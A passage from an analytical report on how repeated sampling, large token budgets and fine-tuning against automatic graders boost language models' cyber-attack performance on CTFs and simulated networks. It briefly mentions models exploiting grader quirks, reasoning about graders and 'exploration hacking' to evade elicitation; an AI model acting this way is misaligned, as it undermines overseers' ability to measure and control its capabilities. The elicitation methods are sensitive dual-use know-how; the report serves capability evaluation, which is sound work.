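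$$E[\text{quality}] = \rho \, m_n$$

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 attempts, mₙ is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen attempt therefore scores 2.5 standard deviations above average but is only about 1.25 better in reality. With 10,000 attempts, the figures are about 3.9 and 1.9. An evaluator who looks only at the score would overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

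The capability keeps rising in this example, which supports the substitute view. But the calculation assumes that the correlation stays at 0.5 even among the most extreme attempts, whereas a large enough search can fill the top of the ranking with attempts that score well only because of the grader's quirks. Training makes this worse because the 5,000 measured outcomes describe the model before training, so the reward model has to score attempts that look less and less like the ones it learned from. Evaluators could measure new outcomes as training goes on, but each round brings back some of the delay and expense that the substitute was meant to avoid.

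Models may also be getting better at noticing what a grader rewards. During the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic saw more reasoning about graders than in earlier models. This makes any gap between the grade and the evaluator's real aim more dangerous, though it doesn't show that the model's scores were inflated.

Anthropic's biology results may show such a gap. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated evaluations for chemical and biological risk, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this domain. If that judgement is right, the automatic scores were not enough to rank the two models correctly, even without anyone optimising against them.

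### Where the three views part

The three views imply different gains from search. If general ability is the limit, cyber scores should level off early as the search budget grows, and switching to a newer model should raise them more than a long search with an old one. If the substitute view is right, a search guided by a good rubric or reward model will also produce large gains outside cybersecurity.

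*The gains from training* are harder to test, because this requires comparing the same model before and after training on cyber tasks. If only pass@1 rose, that would fit the general-ability view, because the model would have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If the trained model also solved tasks that the original could not solve in hundreds of attempts, training with the grader would have added something that sampling could not.

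There is also a dispute about whether cyber grades measure what they seem to. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, the model has to exploit a particular flaw and recover a flag. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. The benchmark relies on a language model to check which flaw was used, so even in cyber a program does not do all the grading. Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, similarly argues that rewarding a model for crashing a program is not enough to train it in security. If cyber graders need this much help, cyber differs less from biology than it seems to. Defenders of the view that automatic grading gives cyber its advantage can answer that the other 69 captures were still successful break-ins.

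The views differ most over how well the substitutes for automatic grading work in biology and persuasion. The substitute view is right only if models that improve on rubrics and reward models also do better when someone carries out the protocol or measures whether people changed their minds. If the gains mostly disappear in those tests, the lack of automatic grading explains why these domains lag. The answer may differ between the two domains, because a survey can measure a change of opinion minutes after a conversation, so evaluators can correct a persuasion reward model far more often than a biology one that has to wait for laboratory results.

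## What repeated sampling and scaffold search gain on cyber tasks

Experiments on search partly support both the argument that automatic grading matters and the argument that general ability does. An older model soon stopped improving on hard tasks, but newer models were still improving at budgets of 50 million tokens or more.

### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues measured how much someone with little money and no outside help could improve a hacking agent. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 open-weight model far weaker than today's, so their results are better evidence about the methods than about current risk. The budget was 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

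Their main benchmark was InterCode CTF, which has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten tasks that the agent could not have solved, mostly because the required servers had shut down. They split the rest into 54 development tasks, for training and tuning, and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. The agent had 20 turns per attempt, where a turn is one action and the response to it. Without any changes, it solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt.

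Wei and colleagues then tried five ways of improving on this.

| Method | When it uses the grader | Average number of the 36 test tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | After each attempt on the target | 15.1 after one attempt, 7.0 after ten |
| More turns per attempt | When the agent submits a flag | 18.7 with 10 turns, 16.2 with 20, 15.1 with 30 |
| Prompt refinement | After each attempt on the target | 16.2 after one attempt, 6.7 after ten |
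| Self-training | On the development tasks | 16.2 before, 16.8 after 5 passes over the training data, 16.6 after 10 |
| Workflow search | On the development tasks | 16.2 before, 13.2 after two rounds, 13.4 after nine |

(The unmodified agent fails 15.1 tasks in one of these counts and 16.2 in the others, so a difference of about one task should not carry much weight.)

The main result is a relative gain of more than 40% over the baseline within the budget. The success rate rose from 0.58 to at least 0.81, or about eight more tasks out of 36, for roughly a dollar per task. But this compares several attempts with one, so an attacker could get the gain only on a target that can be reset.

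*More attempts* helped a lot at first. The second attempt solved 3.6 further tasks on average, and the tenth only 0.3. A curve of the kind proposed in *Large Language Monkeys* fits these averages well:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(-0.54\,k^{-0.40})$$

The curve gives 0.75 for five attempts, which matches the measured value. If it held beyond ten attempts, the agent would need about 60 attempts to solve 90% of the tasks.

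*More turns* stopped helping at 40. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, in one example from the fifth turn to the limit of 60. The limits of extra turns are clearer on harder benchmarks. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 turns to 30, the number of tasks the agent solved in a single attempt rose from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on a benchmark from a New York University competition, and from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench. A program could check these flags just as easily as the high-school ones, but the model was too weak to gain much from the extra turns, as the general-ability view would predict.

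### Why prompt refinement came first, and by how much

In *prompt refinement*, the model reads the record of its last failed attempt, along with its earlier advice to itself, and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. This advice is given to the model at the start of the next attempt. In plain resampling, the model learns nothing from its failed attempts, so it can repeat the same mistake. Five refined attempts left 8.0 tasks unsolved, about as many as seven plain attempts did.

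Wei and colleagues rank this method first of the five at the full budget. They conclude that pass@k from plain resampling understates what an attacker could do, because even a simple refinement does better.

After ten attempts, refinement led plain resampling by only 0.3 tasks. Each refined attempt also used more of the budget, which covered at most 15 refined attempts but up to 33 plain ones. Five refined attempts therefore used about as much as eleven plain ones, and ten plain ones left only 7.0 tasks unsolved. Plain resampling looks like the better choice at small budgets.

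It is also unclear what refinement fixes. Wei and colleagues point out that failures from badly formatted output fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2 over ten refined attempts. But they also fell with plain resampling, from 2.4 to 0.1, so fewer formatting failures can't explain the difference between the two methods. Refinement did slightly better on tasks where the agent got stuck repeating itself or kept submitting wrong flags.

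### Improving the agent before the attack

The other two methods use the grader only on development tasks, so they could also help against a live network that allows only one attempt.

For *self-training*, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the 54 development tasks and fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful runs. They report that the model trained for five passes beat the original on the test tasks across different numbers of attempts. But in their breakdown of failures, the trained model failed slightly more tasks than the original when each got a single attempt. Training for ten passes made the model's attempts less varied. The number of tasks it failed by repeating itself doubled from 0.9 to 1.8, and it gained less from resampling.

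Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours and produced little improvement. But it trained on only 33 runs and ignored failures, so this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do at a larger scale.

*Workflow search* did better on single attempts. After two rounds of search, the agent failed three fewer tasks. Nearly all of that gain came from repairing a fault in the scaffold that led to badly formatted output, which had caused 2.9 failures before the search and caused none afterwards. Seven more rounds produced no further improvement.

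The search was also noisy. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal the model gets, which is only each workflow's average success rate on the development tasks. They ran each workflow five times, for 270 graded attempts per workflow. At a success rate of about 60%, that average has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, and the difference between two workflows' averages has a standard error of up to 4. A search that keeps the highest-scoring workflow will therefore sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

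More repetitions would reduce the noise, but each round took about 2 GPU-hours, so the budget covered only three. The agent's attempts at the tasks used nearly all of that compute, since checking the flags took very little.

Evaluators at the time rarely did even this much. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier cyber evaluations, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic. Five used repeated sampling, with 3 to 30 attempts, and none used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow search.

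### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Newer models make much better use of a long run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, and AISI reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs this long exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so AISI gave the models a tool that condenses the history, and Irregular did something similar.

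Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

$$s(T) \approx s(T_0) + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)$$

Here s is the success rate, T is the number of tokens allowed, T₀ is a starting budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

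Individual runs have cost little so far. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averaged less than $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. But an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, so the total grows quickly.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testing with the smaller budget would have missed some abilities altogether.

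AISI writes that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because many models soon reached a plateau. The models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. This is good evidence that gains from extra budget depend first on a model's ability, since flags were as easy to check before November 2025 as after it, while models got better at using long runs.

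AISI and Irregular found that the older models in their study also gained from larger budgets, though less than the newer ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's results on 71 CTF tasks for ten models, the oldest of which was OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain in its study with Irregular came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

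Even these evaluations did not find the limit of what the models could do, because scores were still rising. Some evaluators accept this deliberately. To track progress over time, AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before models stop completing it reliably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that these estimates cap each task at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable but understates what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

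### Cost per success

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide when to stop each run. Irregular proposes a measure called *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one hard task. For simplicity, assume that every run spends its full allowance.

| Cap per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
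|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $10 | 20 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $50 | 28 | $5,000 | $179 |

These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. The cost per success is lowest at a cap between the two extremes. With a very low cap, most runs end before the model can finish, so the evaluator pays for many failures. With a very high cap, the evaluator pays to extend runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

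The minimum is the point at which to stop a run and start a new one. In the example, raising the cap from $10 to $50 costs another $4,000 and produces eight more successes, at $500 each. Spending the same $4,000 on 400 new runs at $10 would produce about 80. Extending runs makes sense only while the extra money buys more successes than new runs would.

A rational attacker would also budget this way against a target that can be reset. Against a live network, an attacker who fails may not get a second run, so continuing well past the minimum can be worthwhile.

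AISI presents the minimum as a way to get the best estimate of capability without overspending. That works only if the model sometimes solves the task early. If no run succeeds within $10, another thousand runs capped at $10 won't help, and a curve averaged over many tasks can hide this. The tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens are examples. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do should therefore let at least some runs on every task go far beyond the average minimum.

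### Attacks with many steps

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two of AISI's cyber ranges. One simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven.

Larger token budgets helped here too, with progress rising logarithmically and showing no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%. An operator with the money to keep the model running can get this gain without any particular skill.

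Newer models helped far more than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. That is almost a sixfold increase from eighteen months of model development, compared with at most a 1.6-fold increase from ten times the budget. This fits the general-ability view, under which a newer model should beat a longer search. However, scores rose steadily with budget, and under that view they should level off early. Training with automatic graders may also be part of why the newer models are better.

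The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, though AISI later put the total at roughly 20 hours. On the industrial range, the best models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

In AISI tests soon afterwards, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. Repeated attempts still help a lot at these success rates. If attempts are independent, a 30% chance of success on one attempt becomes an 83% chance of at least one success in five.

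AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

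| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range also had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results also don't establish how well such ranges represent attacks on real, defended networks.

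Resampling could have added almost nothing here. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even at that rate at least one of two attempts would succeed 95% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, each success cost about as much as one run. The model needed a long run and the skill to use it. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before.

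### Which gains need a grader during the run

A larger budget can raise a score in several ways, some of which depend more on a grader than others. A model may get further in a longer run. It may try something else after being told that its first answer was wrong. Or the evaluator may run the model many times and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. The last two require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

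McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing up to 999 submitted answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, its score. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. They also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens.

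| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
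| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

All gains are in percentage points. The effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Of the five benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the closest to hacking, because the model can run commands in a computer system. On these two, models kept about 68% and 79% of the gain from resubmitting even when they weren't told whether their answers were right. Splitting the budget into ten runs also added little, and newer models tended to benefit less from it on all five benchmarks. These results are evidence against the view that automatic grading explains most of cyber's advantage, at least for search. As models improve, more of the gain seems to come from one long run in which the model checks its own work.

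However, these figures understate the role of grading because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model got no feedback. Somebody without a grader would have to choose one answer. When the researchers scored runs by a single submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to reach a correct answer and stay with it.

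The other problem is that withholding the evaluator's verdict doesn't withhold all feedback. A model that writes a program can run it and see it fail, and a model attacking a network can see whether a login worked. This feedback can matter a lot, as in AISI's cyber tasks, where the grader reported only whether a model had completed the whole task. A model that advanced from the tenth step of a range to the fifteenth therefore had only the simulated network's responses to judge its progress by.

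A model writing a laboratory protocol gets no responses like those a computer system gives, however long it runs. Easy checking may therefore help cyber search mainly through the system's many small signals along the way, and less through the final flag check.

McFadyen and colleagues could not directly test how much of the gain in cyber depends on the grader, because AISI had run its cyber tasks only with feedback on success. Repeating the 71 CTF tasks without that feedback, and scoring only the model's final flag, would test this.

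## What fine-tuning against an automatic grader adds on cyber tasks

An automatic grader should help most in training, because any improvement also helps against a live network that allows only one attempt. OpenAI trained models this way in 2025, with far more resources than most academic groups have, and found almost no improvement on cyber tasks.

### OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss to hack

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so tests of the released version can miss capabilities that more training could add. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions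 of dollars. They trained the model with the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

The cyber training set contained 264 CTF tasks, which were rated high-school level, rated university level or unrated. The model worked at a command line with security tools installed, and it could browse the web. Solutions to public CTFs are online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked the solution sites they found and any page containing the flag. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level CTFs and five cyber ranges for the final test.

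Training raised the score on the professional CTFs slightly, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 on any of the cyber tests.

Other methods did no better, and none added more than four percentage points. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and tried again after having gpt-oss reword those runs in its own style. They also had the model propose several next actions at each step and pick the best.

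They then asked how far repeated sampling alone could go, and fitted a curve to their results on the professional CTFs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are, from fully independent at 1 to partly repeating earlier attempts at lower values. With an α of 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts, which Wallace and colleagues call a naive estimate. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

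### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues' explanation supports the general-ability view. Their biology model improved mainly because it stopped refusing and learned to browse, and neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a cyber test. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

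Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or dropped a promising approach and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agentic skills, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred CTFs did not fix these problems.

They also admit they may not have elicited the model's full capability. The training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography tasks but none involving previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffold was basic, although earlier work had found agents do better when they can delegate parts of a task to subagents. Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, so the tests could have missed a modest gain.

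The measure may also have hidden an improvement. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals from pass@12, so the scores are presumably pass@12 as well. If training raised the per-attempt success rate on some task from 20% to 50%, that would matter a great deal to an intruder with one attempt, but pass@12 would only rise from 93% to almost 100%. The result is therefore good evidence that training did not let the model solve many new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it did not make the model more reliable.

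### Six studies that found gains

Other researchers report much larger improvements, nearly all with smaller models.

Two papers applied reinforcement learning to hacking exercises. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used code-breaking puzzles that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on experts' written walkthroughs of break-in exercises, then let it practise on live capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks.

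In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine tries to gain full control of it. A program checks success by requiring a random secret that only the machine's administrator can read.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate successful runs by other models, without using reinforcement learning. Their earlier *Cyber-Zero* (2025) did something similar with simulated runs.

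Finally, *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) deals with defence. Its models read descriptions of flaws and attacks and assign them standard labels, which a program can compare with the correct ones.

| Study | Starting model | Training tasks | What training rewarded or copied | Held-out test | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The easy part of 5,000 generated puzzles | 1.0 for the flag, up to 0.8 for correct format and working code | New puzzles, pass@8 | 10% or 35% to 88% |
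| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Over 500 walkthroughs, then high-school CTFs | Matching the expert's commands, then flags and valid commands | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks), pass@3 | 3.0% to 24.2%, and 7.5% to 15.0% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 274 CTFs | 486 runs that captured the flag | 323 CTFs, pass@1 | 22.0% to 31.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | Write-ups of 4,610 CTFs | 9,464 simulated runs | The same 323 CTFs, pass@1 | 22.0% to 33.4% |
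| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Generated machines with ten kinds of weakness | 2,000 successful runs, then +1 for full control and −1 for failure, with a small bonus for speed | 12 machines, ten runs each | 40.8% to 93.3% |
| Alam and colleagues | Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 32,000 questions of 16 types | Matching the correct label, sometimes with partial credit | Average of 12 benchmarks | 27.6–48.6 to 42.1–56.0 |

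The first row has two starting scores because Muzsai and colleagues give 35% in their introduction, while their tables imply 10%. The 10% is the untrained model's score on the full test set, but they describe the trained model's 88% as a score on the easy tasks, so the true gain may be closer to 53 points than to 78. The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the tasks in at least five of its eight attempts.

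The tests that Kong and colleagues used are small. On AutoPenBench, the trained model solved eight tasks and the original solved one, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. On Cybench, the trained model solved six and the original solved three, which could easily be chance.

Even so, the gains are too large and too consistent to dismiss. Something must differ between these studies and OpenAI's.

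### How much came from copying other models

The models may have learned from better models rather than from the grader. Those in the two papers by Zhuo and colleagues clearly did, although the grader still had a role.

For CTF-Dojo, two larger open-weight models attempted 658 tasks, often with a human write-up as a hint. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the runs that captured the flag and removed the hints before training. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9% of the test tasks, more than either of its teachers (30.3% and 24.5%). A student can outperform its teachers because the grader filtered out their failed runs, and the hints probably helped them find some solutions they would have missed alone.

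Cyber-Zero produced a similar gain without running any real targets. One language model played the hacker, and another played the computer, using a human write-up to invent plausible responses. A program still checked the final flag against the one in the write-up. So, at least for training, good records of how experts solved a problem can partly replace a working environment.

Real runs seem to have helped much more than simulated ones, however. Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which would be roughly 950 simulated runs, and it solved 58.2% of the high-school CTFs, slightly less than the 60.4% it solved before this training. The CTF-Dojo model of the same size solved 71.4% after training on 486 real runs. The two data sets came from different teacher models, so the real environment may not account for the whole difference.

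Normann and colleagues tested the model after each training stage, so the effect of imitation can be separated from that of reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised the success rate from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Imitation produced almost three quarters of the total gain. It also prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

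The second stage mostly made the model more reliable, as the general-ability view predicts. It added 17 successes in 120 runs, and 11 of those came from two machines where the model already succeeded about half the time but often ran out of turns.

There is some evidence that training with rewards improves performance in ways that imitation does not. When Kong and colleagues trained their model only to reproduce the experts' walkthroughs, its scores did not change. When they rewarded it for matching the experts' commands, it solved two more tasks on each benchmark. After practicing on live CTFs without the walkthroughs, it solved two more on one benchmark and one more on the other. The large gain on AutoPenBench appeared only when they combined the two stages. Alam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two ways of fine-tuning a model on answers that had passed the same check.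 Reinforcement learning had the highest average for three of their four models.

gpt-oss also imitated a stronger model and gained nothing, so imitation does not explain the difference from OpenAI's result. gpt-oss may already have had much of the training that made the stronger model good.

### What carried over to unfamiliar tasks

The largest gains came on tests that closely resembled the training tasks. Normann and colleagues made sure that none of the passwords, file names or programs on their 12 test machines had appeared in training. But ten of the machines had a kind of weakness the model had practised on, and it succeeded in all ten runs on each of them. Another machine had a kind of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. The model succeeded in two of ten runs on that machine, while Google's larger Gemma 4 31B, with no special training, succeeded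 in all ten.

Normann and colleagues found that training for too long reduced success on unseen machines. With each of the four versions of the reward they tried, success on these machines peaked within the first 400 of 1,000 steps and then fell, even as success on the training machines stayed high. The fall was steepest, from 90% to 75%, with a bonus for finishing in few turns. By then the model often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. The check for success was never wrong, so training against even a perfect grader can give a model habits that suit only the training tasks.

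Muzsai and colleagues also saw little transfer. On picoCTF, a set of 120 mixed tasks, their best models reached a pass@8 of 18%, up from 10% or less, and the model trained without hints reached only 8%. Part of the reason is that 95 of the tasks came with files the agent could not handle well. On a multiple-choice cryptography test, pass@8 rose to 19% for one of three trained models. Random guessing among the eight options would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts about 66% of the time. The models were probably failing to give valid answers, and training made one of them fail less often.

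Four of the 12 benchmarks in *Minerva* match the training tasks, which makes its results look more encouraging at first. The table shows how many points ordinary reinforcement learning added on those four and on the other eight.

| Starting model | Gain on the four matching benchmarks | Gain on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.6 | 0.2 |
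| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.0 | 25.0 |

The Llama models improved almost entirely on what they had practised, while the Qwen models improved more on everything else, probably because they were base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. On a test that required answers in a particular data format, the smaller Qwen model scored 1.2 before training and 32.4 afterwards. It seems unlikely that it knew so little about the subject beforehand, so reinforcement learning probably taught it to answer in a format the grader could read.

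This can also happen with instruction-tuned models. About half of the smaller Llama model's gain on the matching benchmarks came from a single task, rating how severe a flaw is, where its score rose from 2.8 to 56.5. The larger Llama model scored 76.0 on that task without the additional training.

Similarity between training and test tasks explains a lot, but not everything. The CTF-Dojo models trained on tasks from other competitions and still improved on all three test benchmarks. The largest model solved about 32 more tasks after training. About half of these were at high-school level, but it also went from solving two to seven of the 40 professional tasks in Cybench. OpenAI also trained a model on easier CTFs and tested it on professional ones, but that model barely improved.

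### Weaker models had more room to improve

The remaining possible explanation for the difference in gains is the starting model. The model that gained almost nothing has about 120 billion parameters and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, while those that gained a lot have between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

What a model has already learned seems to matter more than its size. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters each gained 5.6 points, while the one with 32 billion gained 9.9. Before training, the model that Normann and colleagues used succeeded 42.1% of the time with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one. After both stages of training, it succeeded around 90% of the time whatever the prompt. Some of the training evidently taught the model how to approach the task, which a model like gpt-oss would largely know already.

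Most of the trained models also remained behind larger models without special training. The best CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero models solved 31.9% and 33.4% of the test tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2%. On AutoPenBench, the model from *Pentest-R1* came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these studies, training brought small models closer to what better models could already do. That is useful to someone who can only run a small model, but it does not show that training against a grader can improve a strong model.

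Privilege escalation is a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every run when it had 20 turns, but with only five turns the small trained model did better, solving 78.3% of runs against 66.7%. The small model's two training stages cost an estimated $121 in computing. A cheaply trained model can therefore beat a much stronger one when turns are limited, within the narrow area it was trained on.

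Speed also accounts for some of the apparent gap between trained and untrained models. DeepSeek V3.2, which had no special training, succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 turns and 92.5% within 60, which was close to the trained model's score. An evaluator who allowed only 20 turns would have credited training with a gain that more turns could also produce.

Zhuo and colleagues found that models other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering became worse at hacking. One solved 12.7% of the CTFs, compared with 23.2% for the general model it was built on, and a smaller one solved none. They conclude that the skills do not transfer. But the smaller model could no longer follow basic instructions, which suggests that narrow training had damaged it. If general skill were all that mattered, training on other computer tasks should help with hacking too, but these results are weak evidence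 against that view, especially compared with the improvement in Claude Opus 5's exploit-writing.

### Failed elicitation or finished work

A small gain from fine-tuning can mean that the evaluators did not train the model well enough, in which case it is more dangerous than it looks. It can also mean that there was little capability left to bring out, so the model's score without fine-tuning is already close to its true capability.

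For gpt-oss, the second reading has more support. Reinforcement learning, imitation and choosing among the model's own proposals are quite different methods, but performance levelled off at about the same point with all three. If one had been badly executed, another might have done better. It also isn't clear that more CTF practice would fix the kinds of failures Wallace and colleagues describe.

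But their sampling estimate suggests otherwise. If 367 attempts would really solve 75% of the professional tasks, the model must be able to solve many tasks on which it usually fails. Reinforcement learning had little chance to make those successes more frequent, because the researchers trained on easier tasks and held back the professional ones to keep the test fair. Training on other tasks of professional difficulty might have helped more, although with successes this rare, many groups of attempts would still contain no successes.

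*Minerva* offers one way around that problem. When none of the model's answers to a question is fully correct, Alam and colleagues show it the right answer, ask it to explain why that answer is right, and then train it to produce the explanation from the question alone. On average, this raised scores 4.3 points above those from ordinary reinforcement learning. The method requires an answer key, as does starting a model partway through a known solution.

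OpenAI's result would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also applied the same training to a weaker model, the obvious candidate being the smaller version of gpt-oss. A large gain there would have shown that the method worked and that gpt-oss had little room to improve. The gains in biology cannot replace this comparison because most of them came from changes that could not help in cybersecurity. The self-training experiment by Wei and colleagues cannot replace it either, because it was too small.

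A third possible reason for a small gain is that the model avoided the behaviour that training would have reinforced. Elicitation by reinforcement learning assumes that the model explores in good faith, but researchers studying *exploration hacking* showed in 2026 that this assumption can fail.

Even if gpt-oss had already gained its cyber capabilities from earlier training, graders may still have mattered, because that training included many software engineering tasks. OpenAI's experiment measured what a few hundred more graded tasks added at the end, so its baseline already included the effect of the earlier graded tasks. Developers could measure that effect by giving the same cyber training to several checkpoints from one model's development. If the gain from cyber training shrank as general training went on, the two kinds of training would be substitutes.

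The distinction matters most for models whose developers deliberately limited their cyber training. If fine-tuning on cyber tasks would close the gap in exploit-writing between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, tests of Opus 5 as released understate what someone who can fine-tune it could achieve. The gpt-oss result gives little reassurance, because that model's remaining weaknesses were in general agentic skill, where Opus 5 is far stronger.

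## Whether an automatic cyber grade measures real capability

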